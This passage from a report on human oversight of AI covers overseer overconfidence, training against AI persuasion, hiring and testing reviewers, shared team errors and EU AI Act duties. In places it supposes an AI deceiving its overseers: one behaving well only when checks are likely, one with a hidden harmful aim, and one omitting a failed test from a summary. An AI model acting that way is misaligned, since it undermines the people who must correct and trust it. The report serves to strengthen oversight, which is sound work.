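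Knowledge and feedback can therefore give people confidence that is worth having. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, confidence mainly protected people who were right.

Many overseers are in a worse position than a weather forecaster. An engineer who approves a harmful change may not learn of it for months, if ever, and she may take the absence of bad news as proof that she was right. Unlike the weather, an AI could also study its reviewer and behave well only when she was likely to check the outcome, which would leave her confidence badly calibrated in the cases she was unlikely to check.

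Some experts do not learn from being told that they were wrong. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* reports research by Kim and Kang in which experts tended to become overconfident after such feedback, apparently because it threatened their identity as experts. The tendency weakened when experts first wrote a short paragraph about values that mattered to them, and these experts learned from the feedback.

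### What overconfident reviewers do

Suppose a reviewer asks a colleague to check any change she is less than 90% sure about. This month she feels 95% sure about 100 changes, so she approves them alone. If she is well calibrated, about five of them are bad. If she is right only 85% of the time when she feels this sure, about 15 are bad, and no colleague sees them. The rule is sensible, but her overconfidence keeps her from asking for help when she needs it.

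Some evidence suggests that overconfident people check AI answers less. In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues classed 59% of participants as relying heavily on ChatGPT. These participants typically pasted in the question and didn't assess the answer critically. But people who used the AI in other ways also overestimated their scores, so the study doesn't show that overconfidence caused the lack of checking.

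Whether overconfident people ask for less help seems to depend on who they are. Among employees who overestimated their security knowledge, Frank and colleagues found a group of older, long-serving staff, mostly men, who contacted the IT help desk less than twice a year on average. A group of well-paid managers, just as prone to overestimate their knowledge, contacted it nearly ten times a year. But help desk requests cover all sorts of problems, so the managers may not have been asking about security.

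Overconfidence can also make people ignore an AI that is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with an AI's advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. The dermatologists who rejected most of an AI's corrections may have made the same mistake.

The danger probably depends on what a reviewer is overconfident about. She may dismiss a sound warning from an AI if she overrates her own judgment, or approve the AI's mistakes if she overrates what they produce together, as the ChatGPT users did. Asking her how good she is at her job would reveal neither problem. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that people's claims to expertise are only modestly related to how well they later perform. Comparing her confidence in particular approvals with how those approvals turned out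 would be more informative.

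## Can people be trained to resist?

Training and warnings can make people harder for an AI to persuade. There is much less evidence that they make people better at telling sound advice from misleading advice, partly because many researchers measured only how often people gave in. Warnings at the right moment seem to work better than courses taken beforehand, which fits the finding from phishing research that people can know about a trick without thinking of it in time.

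### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

The most direct test of AI literacy training is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions as well as ordinary medical sources. Half got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, marked the diagnoses and reasoning.

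Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed advice also made physicians less likely to put the right diagnosis first (76.1%, compared with 90.5%).

Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large:

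14.0 × 6/3 = 28 points

According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the group average.

Twenty hours of training wasn't enough to protect these physicians, who still lost 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much, if at all, the course reduced the loss.

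The trial also compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives some idea of how much good advice helps. AI-trained physicians in Pakistan scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If ChatGPT was about as helpful in Qazi's trial, a loss of 28 points would leave physicians roughly where they would have been without AI. This comparison is loose because the cases may have differed in difficulty, but it suggests the gap might reflect the absence of good advice as much as harm from bad advice. In the earlier trial, the language model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so trained physicians also failed to use some good advice.

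A follow-up trial added help while physicians were making their decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, beside each suggestion, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

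A traffic-light rating marks which suggestions a physician should doubt, which a course can't do, so it can improve her discernment without making her generally suspicious. It would help much less with a falsehood that the three models doing the rating also failed to detect.

### A warning before the conversation

Much shorter lessons can reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that usually argued against their existing opinion. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. Without this warning, the AI moved people's opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that change by 48%. Also telling people which way the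 AI would argue made no clear further difference, so they may have needed a reminder more than information.

The warning barely lowered people's general trust in AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that its effect was at least somewhat targeted. This is weak evidence of discernment, because a person can trust AI in general and still reject everything one AI says. The topics had no agreed right answers and the AI was always trying to persuade, so the experiments couldn't test whether warned people still accepted true claims. A warning may also lead people to reject true claims. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, the warning helped those people keep mistaken beliefs about economics.

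In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate method, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated sample answers, and picked which of two replies would earn the higher reward. Some of the examples dealt with manipulation. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then interacted with an AI that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no particular reason, or recommended certain hotels.

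The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial, a result that barely reached statistical significance. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The tutorial reduced persuasion in all three situations, including the honest charity appeal, and Fan, Ge and colleagues concede that it seems to build general resistance. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial offered more to the charity (an average of $72, against $63) and less to the AI with no cause ($43, against $61), which hints at some discernment. But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and nobody had to pay real money.

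The tutorial also raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. An employer who tested overseers with such a questionnaire after a course could therefore see their scores improve even if they were no better at resisting persuasion.

### Warnings while the AI is talking

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) compared lessons given before a conversation with warnings given during it. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with an AI instructed to manipulate them in ten of its 28 replies. In one reply, it warmly praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative.

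Two groups read a briefing on five kinds of manipulation before they started, and one of them also had to write an example. Two other groups got no briefing, but a cartoon dog warned them by barking whenever a separate AI detected manipulation. One could dismiss the warning, while the other had to reply to it in writing before continuing.

| Help | How often people followed manipulated recommendations |
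|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings they had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings produced a statistically significant improvement. On the hotel choice, 50% of people without help picked the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. With 30 people in each group, the experiment is too small to rank the four kinds of help reliably, but it doesn't support the idea that forcing people to reflect protects them more.

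No form of help clearly made people better at recognising manipulation. They could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the planned manipulations. People who were better at telling real news from false news flagged slightly more of them but followed the AI's recommendations about as often as everyone else, so recognising manipulation and resisting it seem to be partly separate skills.

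The table covers only manipulated recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also put people off good ones. That matters because, in the group with dismissable warnings, about a third of the warnings appeared on replies where the researchers hadn't planned any manipulation.

A more detailed interface had a larger effect in Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their 488 participants sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For some, the interface highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and explained what the AI might gain. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's aim. Smith and colleagues note that badly calibrated warnings can make people distrust AI indiscriminately, but their experiment couldn't detect this because every participant dealt with a manipulative AI.

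### Phishing training

Phishing training has had larger tests in real workplaces than any form of AI literacy training, and the results are discouraging. Ho and colleagues ran ten mock phishing campaigns at UC San Diego Health to test both the annual security course and the "embedded" training that people see after clicking on a mock email. HR Dive reports no significant difference in how often employees fell for the emails, whether or not they had recently been trained. The German technology site heise reports an overall improvement of only 1.7 percent.

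About 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging. So the trial is strong evidence against phishing training as large organisations usually deliver it, but much weaker evidence about what an attentive person could learn. An employer could require overseers to complete a proper course, but the physicians in Qazi's study had completed one and still fell for bad advice.

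The content of the training may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* summarises a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues on 355 university students and staff. Mindfulness training, which teaches people to pay deliberate attention to what they are doing, made participants less susceptible to phishing than either extra training in rules or no training. This fits Wash's account of experts who know the warning signs but have to remember to look for them.

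Click rates can't show whether training improves discernment, however, because they leave out the genuine messages that trained employees ignored or reported.

### Inoculation against misinformation

Research on false news has done the most to separate discernment from suspicion. Much of it concerns inoculation, an idea developed in the early 1960s by William McGuire, who also devised the model of intelligence and persuasion. He proposed that, as with a vaccine, exposing people to a weakened form of a misleading argument, along with a warning and a rebuttal, should better prepare them for the full-strength version.

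Modern versions of inoculation training teach people about manipulation techniques instead of particular arguments. In the online game *Bad News*, players take the role of someone who produces misinformation. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five short videos on common techniques. One of its studies ran a video as a YouTube advertisement, and viewers became better at identifying the techniques in headlines.

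Early studies of the games typically reported that players rated false news as less reliable after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five of these studies. They found that players had become more likely to call both false and true news false. When the true and false items were comparable, the games hadn't improved players' ability to tell them apart.

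Even comparing belief in true and false news can mislead researchers, as Higham and co-authors explain in a separate paper. Suppose a reader starts out accepting nearly everything, then becomes stricter without getting any better at judging news. These invented figures show what happens:

| | True news accepted | False news accepted | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 96% | 60% | 36 points | 1.5 |
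| After | 89% | 40% | 49 points | 1.5 |

The gap grows by 13 points even though d′, the measure of discernment, hasn't changed. The reader rejects more of both true and false news, and the gap widens only because she was accepting almost all the true news to begin with. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoided this problem by using people's full range of ratings to plot how many true and false items they would accept at every level of strictness.

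Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and concluded that games and videos both improve discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the experiments came from the same extended research group. If the false items shared an unrealistic feature that gave them away, adding more experiments wouldn't remove the problem. Stafford also cites an independent study from 2024 in which inoculation increased scepticism but not discernment.

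Another pooled analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, supports the critics. It covers 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter without improving their discernment. Of the methods it compared, only paying people for correct answers improved discernment without making them stricter, which suggests that many people had skills they weren't bothering to use. After the interventions, more educated and more analytical people showed better discernment, but they also became stricter.

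The disagreement may come partly from differences in what people had to recognise. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation but didn't help them tell true information from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Emotional language is a poor guide to truth because true stories can use it and false ones can do without it. An overseer trained to notice scapegoating and alarmist wording would find neither in a calm technical summary that leaves out a failed test.

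Inoculation may also wear off fast. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the effect of a video about emotional manipulation decayed within 48 hours. If protection lasts only days, a yearly course would leave overseers unprotected for most of the year. The paper also reports showing the same video to Twitter users as an advertisement, with no meaningful change in what they posted, but this is weak evidence about the video because only about 7.5% of the targeted users could have seen it.

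### Training in reasoning

Courses on cognitive biases have a somewhat better record, at least on tests of the biases they teach. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, gave people a single training session with an instructional video or a computer game. The training covered biases that matter in intelligence analysis, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

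Those tests closely resembled the training. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) examined the harder question of whether people use what they have learned when nothing reminds them of it. The study's 290 graduate students received the training either before or after an apparently unrelated business case. In the case, which was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, they decided whether a racing team should compete despite a possible engine problem. Students trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, which was to race, than those trained after it.

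This is encouraging, because an engineer deciding whether to release software faces a similar choice. But the cautious choice was the right one in this case, so a course that only made students more cautious would have produced the same result. A second case, in which the alarming evidence turned out to be harmless, would have shown whether the students had become more discerning. The case also didn't include anyone trying to mislead them.

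There is little evidence about longer courses in applied rationality. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques, surveyed people before its workshops and about a year afterwards. Most of the measures were self-reports, and there was no comparison group. Such a survey can show that people feel the workshop changed them, but not whether it made them harder for an AI to mislead.

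### Biases as ammunition

Yudkowsky worries that this kind of teaching can do harm, because people remember the list of biases when they want to reject an argument and forget it when they like their own conclusions. He describes telling a man how clever people can argue themselves into mistakes. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being one of those people, without identifying a flaw in the statement. Yudkowsky calls this a "fully general counterargument", an objection that works equally well against true and false claims.

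The data don't support the strongest form of this worry, that learning about biases generally makes people's judgment worse. In Morewedge's experiments, training in biases reduced them, including the bias blind spot. In the analysis of 30 misinformation experiments, lessons about bias had no significant effect on discernment or strictness. Stagnaro and colleagues' large study also found that more numerate people showed no more political bias, though it measured skill with numbers, not knowledge of biases.

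A weaker form of the worry has better support. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning gave people a reason to dismiss sound arguments from ChatGPT, and teaching overseers that AI systems flatter, invent facts and hide their motives could give them a similar reason to dismiss true reports. If an AI reports a serious fault the evening before a release, an overseer may find it convenient to reply that these models always exaggerate, and sometimes the AI will be exaggerating.

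A proper test would randomly assign people to a course on bias, then show them sound and unsound arguments for conclusions they like and dislike. Yudkowsky's theory predicts that the course would make people reject more sound arguments for unwelcome conclusions, with little change for welcome ones. His remedy is to teach people about motivated reasoning before he mentions anyone else's overconfidence, so that they look for the problem in themselves first. That seems sensible and easy to do, but the training experiments didn't test whether the order of the lessons matters.

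### Refusing to be argued into things

Alexander's more radical remedy is to ignore convincing arguments in fields he knows little about and keep his original view, even if he can't find the flaw. As a young man he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other cranks were just as persuasive, and their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that in such fields, finding an argument convincing told him almost nothing about whether it was true.

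Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the reasoning exact:

odds after being persuaded = odds before × P(persuaded if the claim is true) / P(persuaded if it is false)

If false arguments persuade someone as often as true ones, the fraction is 1, and finding an argument persuasive gives her no reason to change her mind. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment allows a rough estimate of the fraction, based on the percentages of people whom advisers persuaded on the last question when the advisers were right and when the advisers were wrong.

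AI adviser: 78 / 63 ≈ 1.2

human adviser: 65 / 33 ≈ 2.0

Someone who thought a claim was as likely to be true as false should therefore be only about 55% sure of it after an AI convinces her, compared with 66% after a human does. Alexander is close to right about AI when it comes to members of the public facing hard puzzles.

Alexander is less right about people who know the subject. For the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, the same calculation gives about 1.8 (64 / 35). He allows for this, since he still trusts his own reasoning in most matters and refuses only carefully constructed arguments in unfamiliar fields.

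Refusing to be persuaded also blocks true arguments. Suppose an AI disputes a reviewer's judgment 100 times and is right in 80 of those cases. If it persuades her as often as it persuaded Jones's participants, she will accept about 62 sound corrections and 13 false ones. Refusing every argument would prevent the 13 mistakes but lose the 62 sound corrections, which is worthwhile only if accepting a false correction does about five times as much harm as missing a sound one. As in the medical comparison, resistance helps when the AI is usually wrong, but a reviewer who suspects manipulation usually doesn't know how often the AI is wrong.

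A narrower rule would have a smaller downside. She could refuse to approve anything because of an argument alone, but respond to a good argument by looking at evidence the AI doesn't control. She could then still act on true arguments, only more slowly.

Either rule also depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If an alarm has halted a release, the release stays halted when she ignores an AI agent's brilliant argument that the alarm is false. But if the software accepts any change that nobody objects to within an hour, doing nothing lets the agent's change through.

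## Which people should be chosen as overseers?

If courses can't reliably make overseers more discerning, an employer can try to hire people who already are. One estimate of what that might gain comes from Jones and colleagues, whose participants gave way to the AI 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation they scored higher on need for cognition. An employer who hired the top tenth of applicants on that questionnaire would get people averaging about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean:

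1.75 × 3.9 ≈ 7 points

In the same experiments, telling people the correct answers cut the success of an AI that was always wrong by 27 points. Feedback therefore looks about four times as effective as selecting overseers very strictly.

The comparison is only a rough guide, because both figures come from one research programme and the first is a correlation. A correlation can be enough for hiring, since an employer doesn't need to know why high scorers resist manipulation. But it has to hold among applicants, and this one was measured in psychology students whose answers didn't affect whether they got a job. If applicants' scores were half as spread out as the students', the gain would fall to about 3.4 points. The figure for feedback is limited too, because feedback made people easier to deceive when the AI had been right four times before it lied.

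### Test scores, experience and samples of the work

Personnel psychologists have spent decades comparing ways to choose staff. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises how well common measures predict job performance. The last column below is each correlation multiplied by 1.75, which gives how many standard deviations above average the top-scoring tenth of applicants would perform.

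| What the employer measures | Correlation with job performance | Gain from hiring the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 (newer estimate 0.23) | 0.54 (0.40) |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.12 |

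A much-cited 1998 summary put the correlation with job performance at 0.51 for ability tests and 0.54 for work samples. Sackett and colleagues argue that these estimates were too high because earlier researchers over-adjusted for the narrow range of scores among people who already had the job. Ability tests still predict performance to some degree, but job-specific measures tend to predict it better than general ones. Ability tests also show the widest gap between the average scores of Black and White Americans (0.79 standard deviations, against 0.23 for structured interviews), so relying on them heavily could produce a less diverse team.

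These figures describe ordinary job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A supervisor can see that a reviewer is slow or careless, but not that an AI deceived the reviewer if nobody has discovered it. The table is therefore better evidence about who will be a good employee than about who will resist manipulation.

Years of experience come last, and a second analysis supports this. In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) conclude that the experience measures employers use to screen applicants are generally poor predictors of performance, with a correlation of 0.06 across 44 samples totaling 11,785 people.

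This seems to conflict with the medical experiments, in which veterans usually resisted wrong advice better than beginners. But many of those beginners were still learning the task, whereas most job applicants are past the stage when people learn fastest. Applicants' experience may also be in different work. An engineer with 15 years in databases may be close to a beginner when an AI agent changes the encryption code.

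An employer should test applicants on the kinds of claim they will have to judge as overseers. If they will review encryption code, the employer should give them encryption code that contains a fault, with a confident explanation of why it is safe. A degree or a senior job title is a weak substitute, though it may help an employer decide whom to test.

### What airports learned about choosing screeners

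Airport X-ray screeners face some of the same difficulties as AI overseers. They approve a long stream of mostly harmless bags, have a few seconds for each at busy times, and almost never see a real bomb. The big difference is that an AI can argue with its overseer.

Researchers divide a baggage screener's task into two parts. One is knowing which objects are forbidden and what they look like on an X-ray, which improves a lot with training. The other is picking out an object that lies at an odd angle, behind other things or in a crowded bag, which improves much less. This suggests testing applicants on how well they pick out obscured objects, and teaching them which objects are forbidden and what they look like after they are hired.

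The X-Ray Object Recognition Test does this with 256 black-and-white images, half of which contain a gun or a knife. Applicants see each image for four seconds. In *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* (2006), Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger compared 101 screeners selected using the test with 453 selected through an interview, an English test and a check for colour blindness. Both groups then took a different test, which covered all kinds of forbidden items.

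The screeners who had passed the recognition test did better, although they had only about a year's experience and the others averaged almost ten. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the groups differed in other ways. For example, the more experienced group was 14 years older on average and 31% male, compared with 70% male for the group that had passed the test. After the researchers adjusted for age and experience, the method of selection still accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores.

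The more useful evidence compares test scores with performance at work. Among 86 screeners, scores on the recognition test correlated at 0.41 with how well they detected fake threats on the job over 17 months, and scores on the test of forbidden items correlated at 0.54. The second test mainly measures knowledge, so knowledge of the specific threats predicted performance at least as well as raw visual ability did. The screeners also took a multiple-choice quiz on security rules, but its correlations with the two detection tests were only about 0.27 and 0.26. An employer who tests overseers on AI policy may likewise learn little about whether they can find a fault.

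*Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (2018) also reports that American officers who did well on 72 simulated bags in a mobile app were faster and more accurate at the real checkpoint. CASRA (2020) states that screeners chosen with the recognition test perform better on the job, but CASRA is a centre that offers the test, so it has an interest in the result.

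A similar test for overseers would take much longer. The screeners' test is practical because viewing 256 images at four seconds each takes about 17 minutes. If a realistic code review takes ten minutes, even 72 of them would take 12 hours. A hiring test for overseers will have to use far fewer cases, so it can weed out people who miss nearly everything but can't rank the rest precisely.

### Slipping known faults into the queue

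Airports avoid this problem by continuing to test screeners after hiring them. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener that the threat was fake. These fake threats are seeded test cases, meaning cases with a known answer that an employer slips into ordinary work. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to the psychologist Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar operators and factory inspectors more efficient.

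An overseer's version might be a code change with a hidden fault and a misleading explanation. The software would keep the change out of the product whatever she decided, and she would soon learn the answer. This would both measure her performance and give her the ground-truth feedback that Jones and colleagues found valuable. She would also encounter deception more often, which would give her a reason to keep looking for it.

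The test also has to include changes that are sound, or the most stubborn reviewer would score best. For the same reason, Hardmeier and colleagues counted screeners' false alarms as well as their missed threats.

Testing overseers with seeded cases also takes a long time. Hardmeier and colleagues warn that results from fake threats are reliable only with a large library of realistic images and several months of data. Tests of overseers need many cases too. If a reviewer really falls for 30% of false claims, her result on 20 seeded cases could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%. On 200 cases it would usually fall between 24% and 36%, but at two cases a week she would need almost two years to see them all.

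Over shorter periods, seeded cases can expose a very weak reviewer or show how a whole team is doing. Deciding which of two good colleagues is better takes longer. After a dozen cases, the difference between their scores is mostly due to luck, so it is a poor basis for promoting one of them.

A harder problem is that a library contains only the tricks its makers thought of, so a reviewer could become excellent at spotting those and still miss a new one. The test would be closer to real manipulation if an AI wrote the misleading explanations and answered her questions about them, but it still wouldn't show how well she would resist a more capable system that had studied her for months.

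### Thinking style and knowing when to ask

Applicants can easily fake questionnaires about thinking because they can see which answers will get them the job. Anyone who wants to be an overseer will say that they enjoy hard problems. The short trick problems that measure cognitive reflection are harder to fake, but some are famous, and someone who has seen the bat-and-ball problem before can answer it correctly without reflecting.

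An employer could use a work sample that gives each applicant an AI agent's summary of a test run, together with the full log, and record whether they open the log. This is closer to an overseer's work than the questionnaire is, and job-specific measures predicted job performance better in Sackett and colleagues' table, which is another reason to prefer the work sample. The questionnaire could still be useful alongside it, because combinations of up to five common measures had an average correlation of 0.47 with job performance, higher than any single measure in the table.

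Calibration is worth measuring at the same time, and doing so takes almost no extra effort. Both of the screeners' tests asked people how sure they were of each decision. Two applicants might each approve three faulty changes out of ten, but one felt certain about all three while the other reported doubts about two. They would have the same score, but the second would probably have asked a colleague about those two before approving them.

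The employer can't be sure of the difference from only three mistakes each, so they should treat this as a first impression and keep recording confidence on seeded cases after hiring.

### Why three good reviewers can fail together

Important approvals often need more than one person, so an employer is really choosing a team. Say each of three reviewers falls for 30% of an AI's false claims. If their errors are independent, the chance that a false claim fools a majority is:

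3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%

and the chance that it fools all three is:

0.3³ ≈ 3%

If the reviewers all fall for the same claims, both figures are 30%, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between. In the middle column below, 20% of the false claims fool everyone, and each reviewer independently falls for one in eight of the rest, so each still falls for 30% overall.

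| Approval needs | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three reviewers | 22% | 23% | 30% |
| All three reviewers | 3% | 20% | 30% |

Requiring all reviewers to approve a change looks like an excellent safeguard when their errors are independent, but it loses most of its value if a fifth of the false claims can fool the whole team. It also blocks more sound changes than majority rule does. If each of three reviewers independently rejects 10% of sound changes by mistake, requiring unanimity blocks 27% of them, while requiring a majority blocks only 3%.

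Similar experts are likely to share errors because they learned the same methods and make the same assumptions. If three reviewers all treat a passed test suite as proof that code is safe, an AI can fool all three with unsafe code that passes the tests.

There is little direct evidence on whether people overseeing an AI tend to make the same errors, but people's errors can cluster strongly on some questions. When 90 students answered Jones and colleagues' questions without any AI, the share who were right ranged from 19% on a question about a canoe to 88% on one about a lottery. If three such students had voted on the canoe question, the majority would have been wrong about 91% of the time. Most of the students apparently shared a tempting wrong intuition, which adding more voters wouldn't have corrected. Because they answered unaided, the result doesn't show whether an AI's arguments would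 fool the same people.

Employers could measure the overlap by giving several reviewers the same seeded cases. Suppose an employer has reviewer A and wants a second person who must also approve each change. Candidate B falls for 30% of the seeded false claims and candidate C for 35%, but A and B both fall for the same claim in 25% of cases, and A and C in only 11%. C is the better partner, even though C is fooled more often individually, because fewer than half as many false claims would get past the pair.

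The usual way to look for someone like C is to choose overseers from different backgrounds. A security engineer may distrust an explanation that satisfies the feature's designer, and someone from customer support may know that users do something the AI calls impossible.

Each member of a team of overseers has to be able to judge the claim. Suppose an expert falls for 20% of an AI's false claims about encryption, and is joined by two colleagues from other fields who can't follow the argument and fall for 60% each. Even if all their errors are independent, a majority of this team accepts about 46% of the false claims, more than twice as many as the expert would alone. If the two colleagues simply follow the expert, the team accepts 20%, so the company pays two extra people without reducing the error rate.

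Giving every member a veto reduces the figure to about 7%, but colleagues who can't follow the argument will also veto sound changes. It seems better to divide the work so that each person judges only the part they know. The security engineer could check the encryption while the support specialist checks the claim about users. They should also record their decisions before discussing them, because otherwise the whole group can adopt the most confident person's mistake.

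### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for overseers only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The system's provider must enable them to meet the requirements of Article 14, including awareness of automation bias.

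When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the European Commission's text of Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks prevent one reviewer from copying the other, but two people with the same training can still make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

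None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU product laws. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, and robot-assisted surgery as an example of AI in a product.

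The rules do not apply to systems put on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. They probably do not apply at all to an engineer who reviews an AI agent's code for an ordinary app.

The same regulation softened a broader duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate, but now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The change may matter little for manipulation, since in Fan, Ge and colleagues' experiment, people who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were no harder to persuade.

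*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may be difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address a system's design and the setting in which people use it, both of which can cause the bias. An overseer who knows about automation bias can still have too many approvals to review each one carefully.

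The requirement for competence is just as easy to satisfy on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the postponement, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who has the job and the authority, but not how often that person approves a false claim or blocks a sound one. Neither Article 14 nor the staffing rule in Article 26 requires anyone to measure these errors.

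## Should oversight staff be rotated, and how often?

Rotation means moving overseers to other work after a set time, as American and European rules require of company auditors. A reviewer who spends years with one AI may come to trust it too much or stop paying attention, and the AI may learn what persuades her. A replacement starts without that history but knows less about the work and may trust the AI just as readily. Nobody seems to have tested rotation on people overseeing AI, so the case for it rests on studies of how trust develops and on experience with auditors and public officials. That evidence doesn't support rotating people often, and some cheaper measures look at least as promising.

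### Does trust grow with time?

People tend to grow closer to an AI in studies that follow them for days or weeks. It is unclear whether they also accept more of its mistakes.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. With each session, people felt slightly closer to the model, thought it slightly more competent and were slightly more willing to take its advice (by about 0.08 standard deviations). At the end, they also judged the model's suggested uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Nobody did this task on the first day, so we can't tell whether five days of contact made them less critical.

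Two of the study's three groups also became less comfortable asking friends or experts for advice. If the same happened at work, a long-serving reviewer might stop asking colleagues for the second opinion that would catch her mistakes.

People can grow more attached to an AI without thinking any better of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Their sadness when the conversations ended rose by about two points a week on a 100-point scale, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Over the same period they felt less understood by the AI and rated it about as helpful as before. An attached reviewer might therefore judge an agent's code fairly but hesitate to recommend switching the agent off.

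These participants were discussing politics or their private lives. Evidence from work is more mixed. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time although they knew it was imperfect. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which people rated AI as more reliable in later waves, but AI may have improved between waves.

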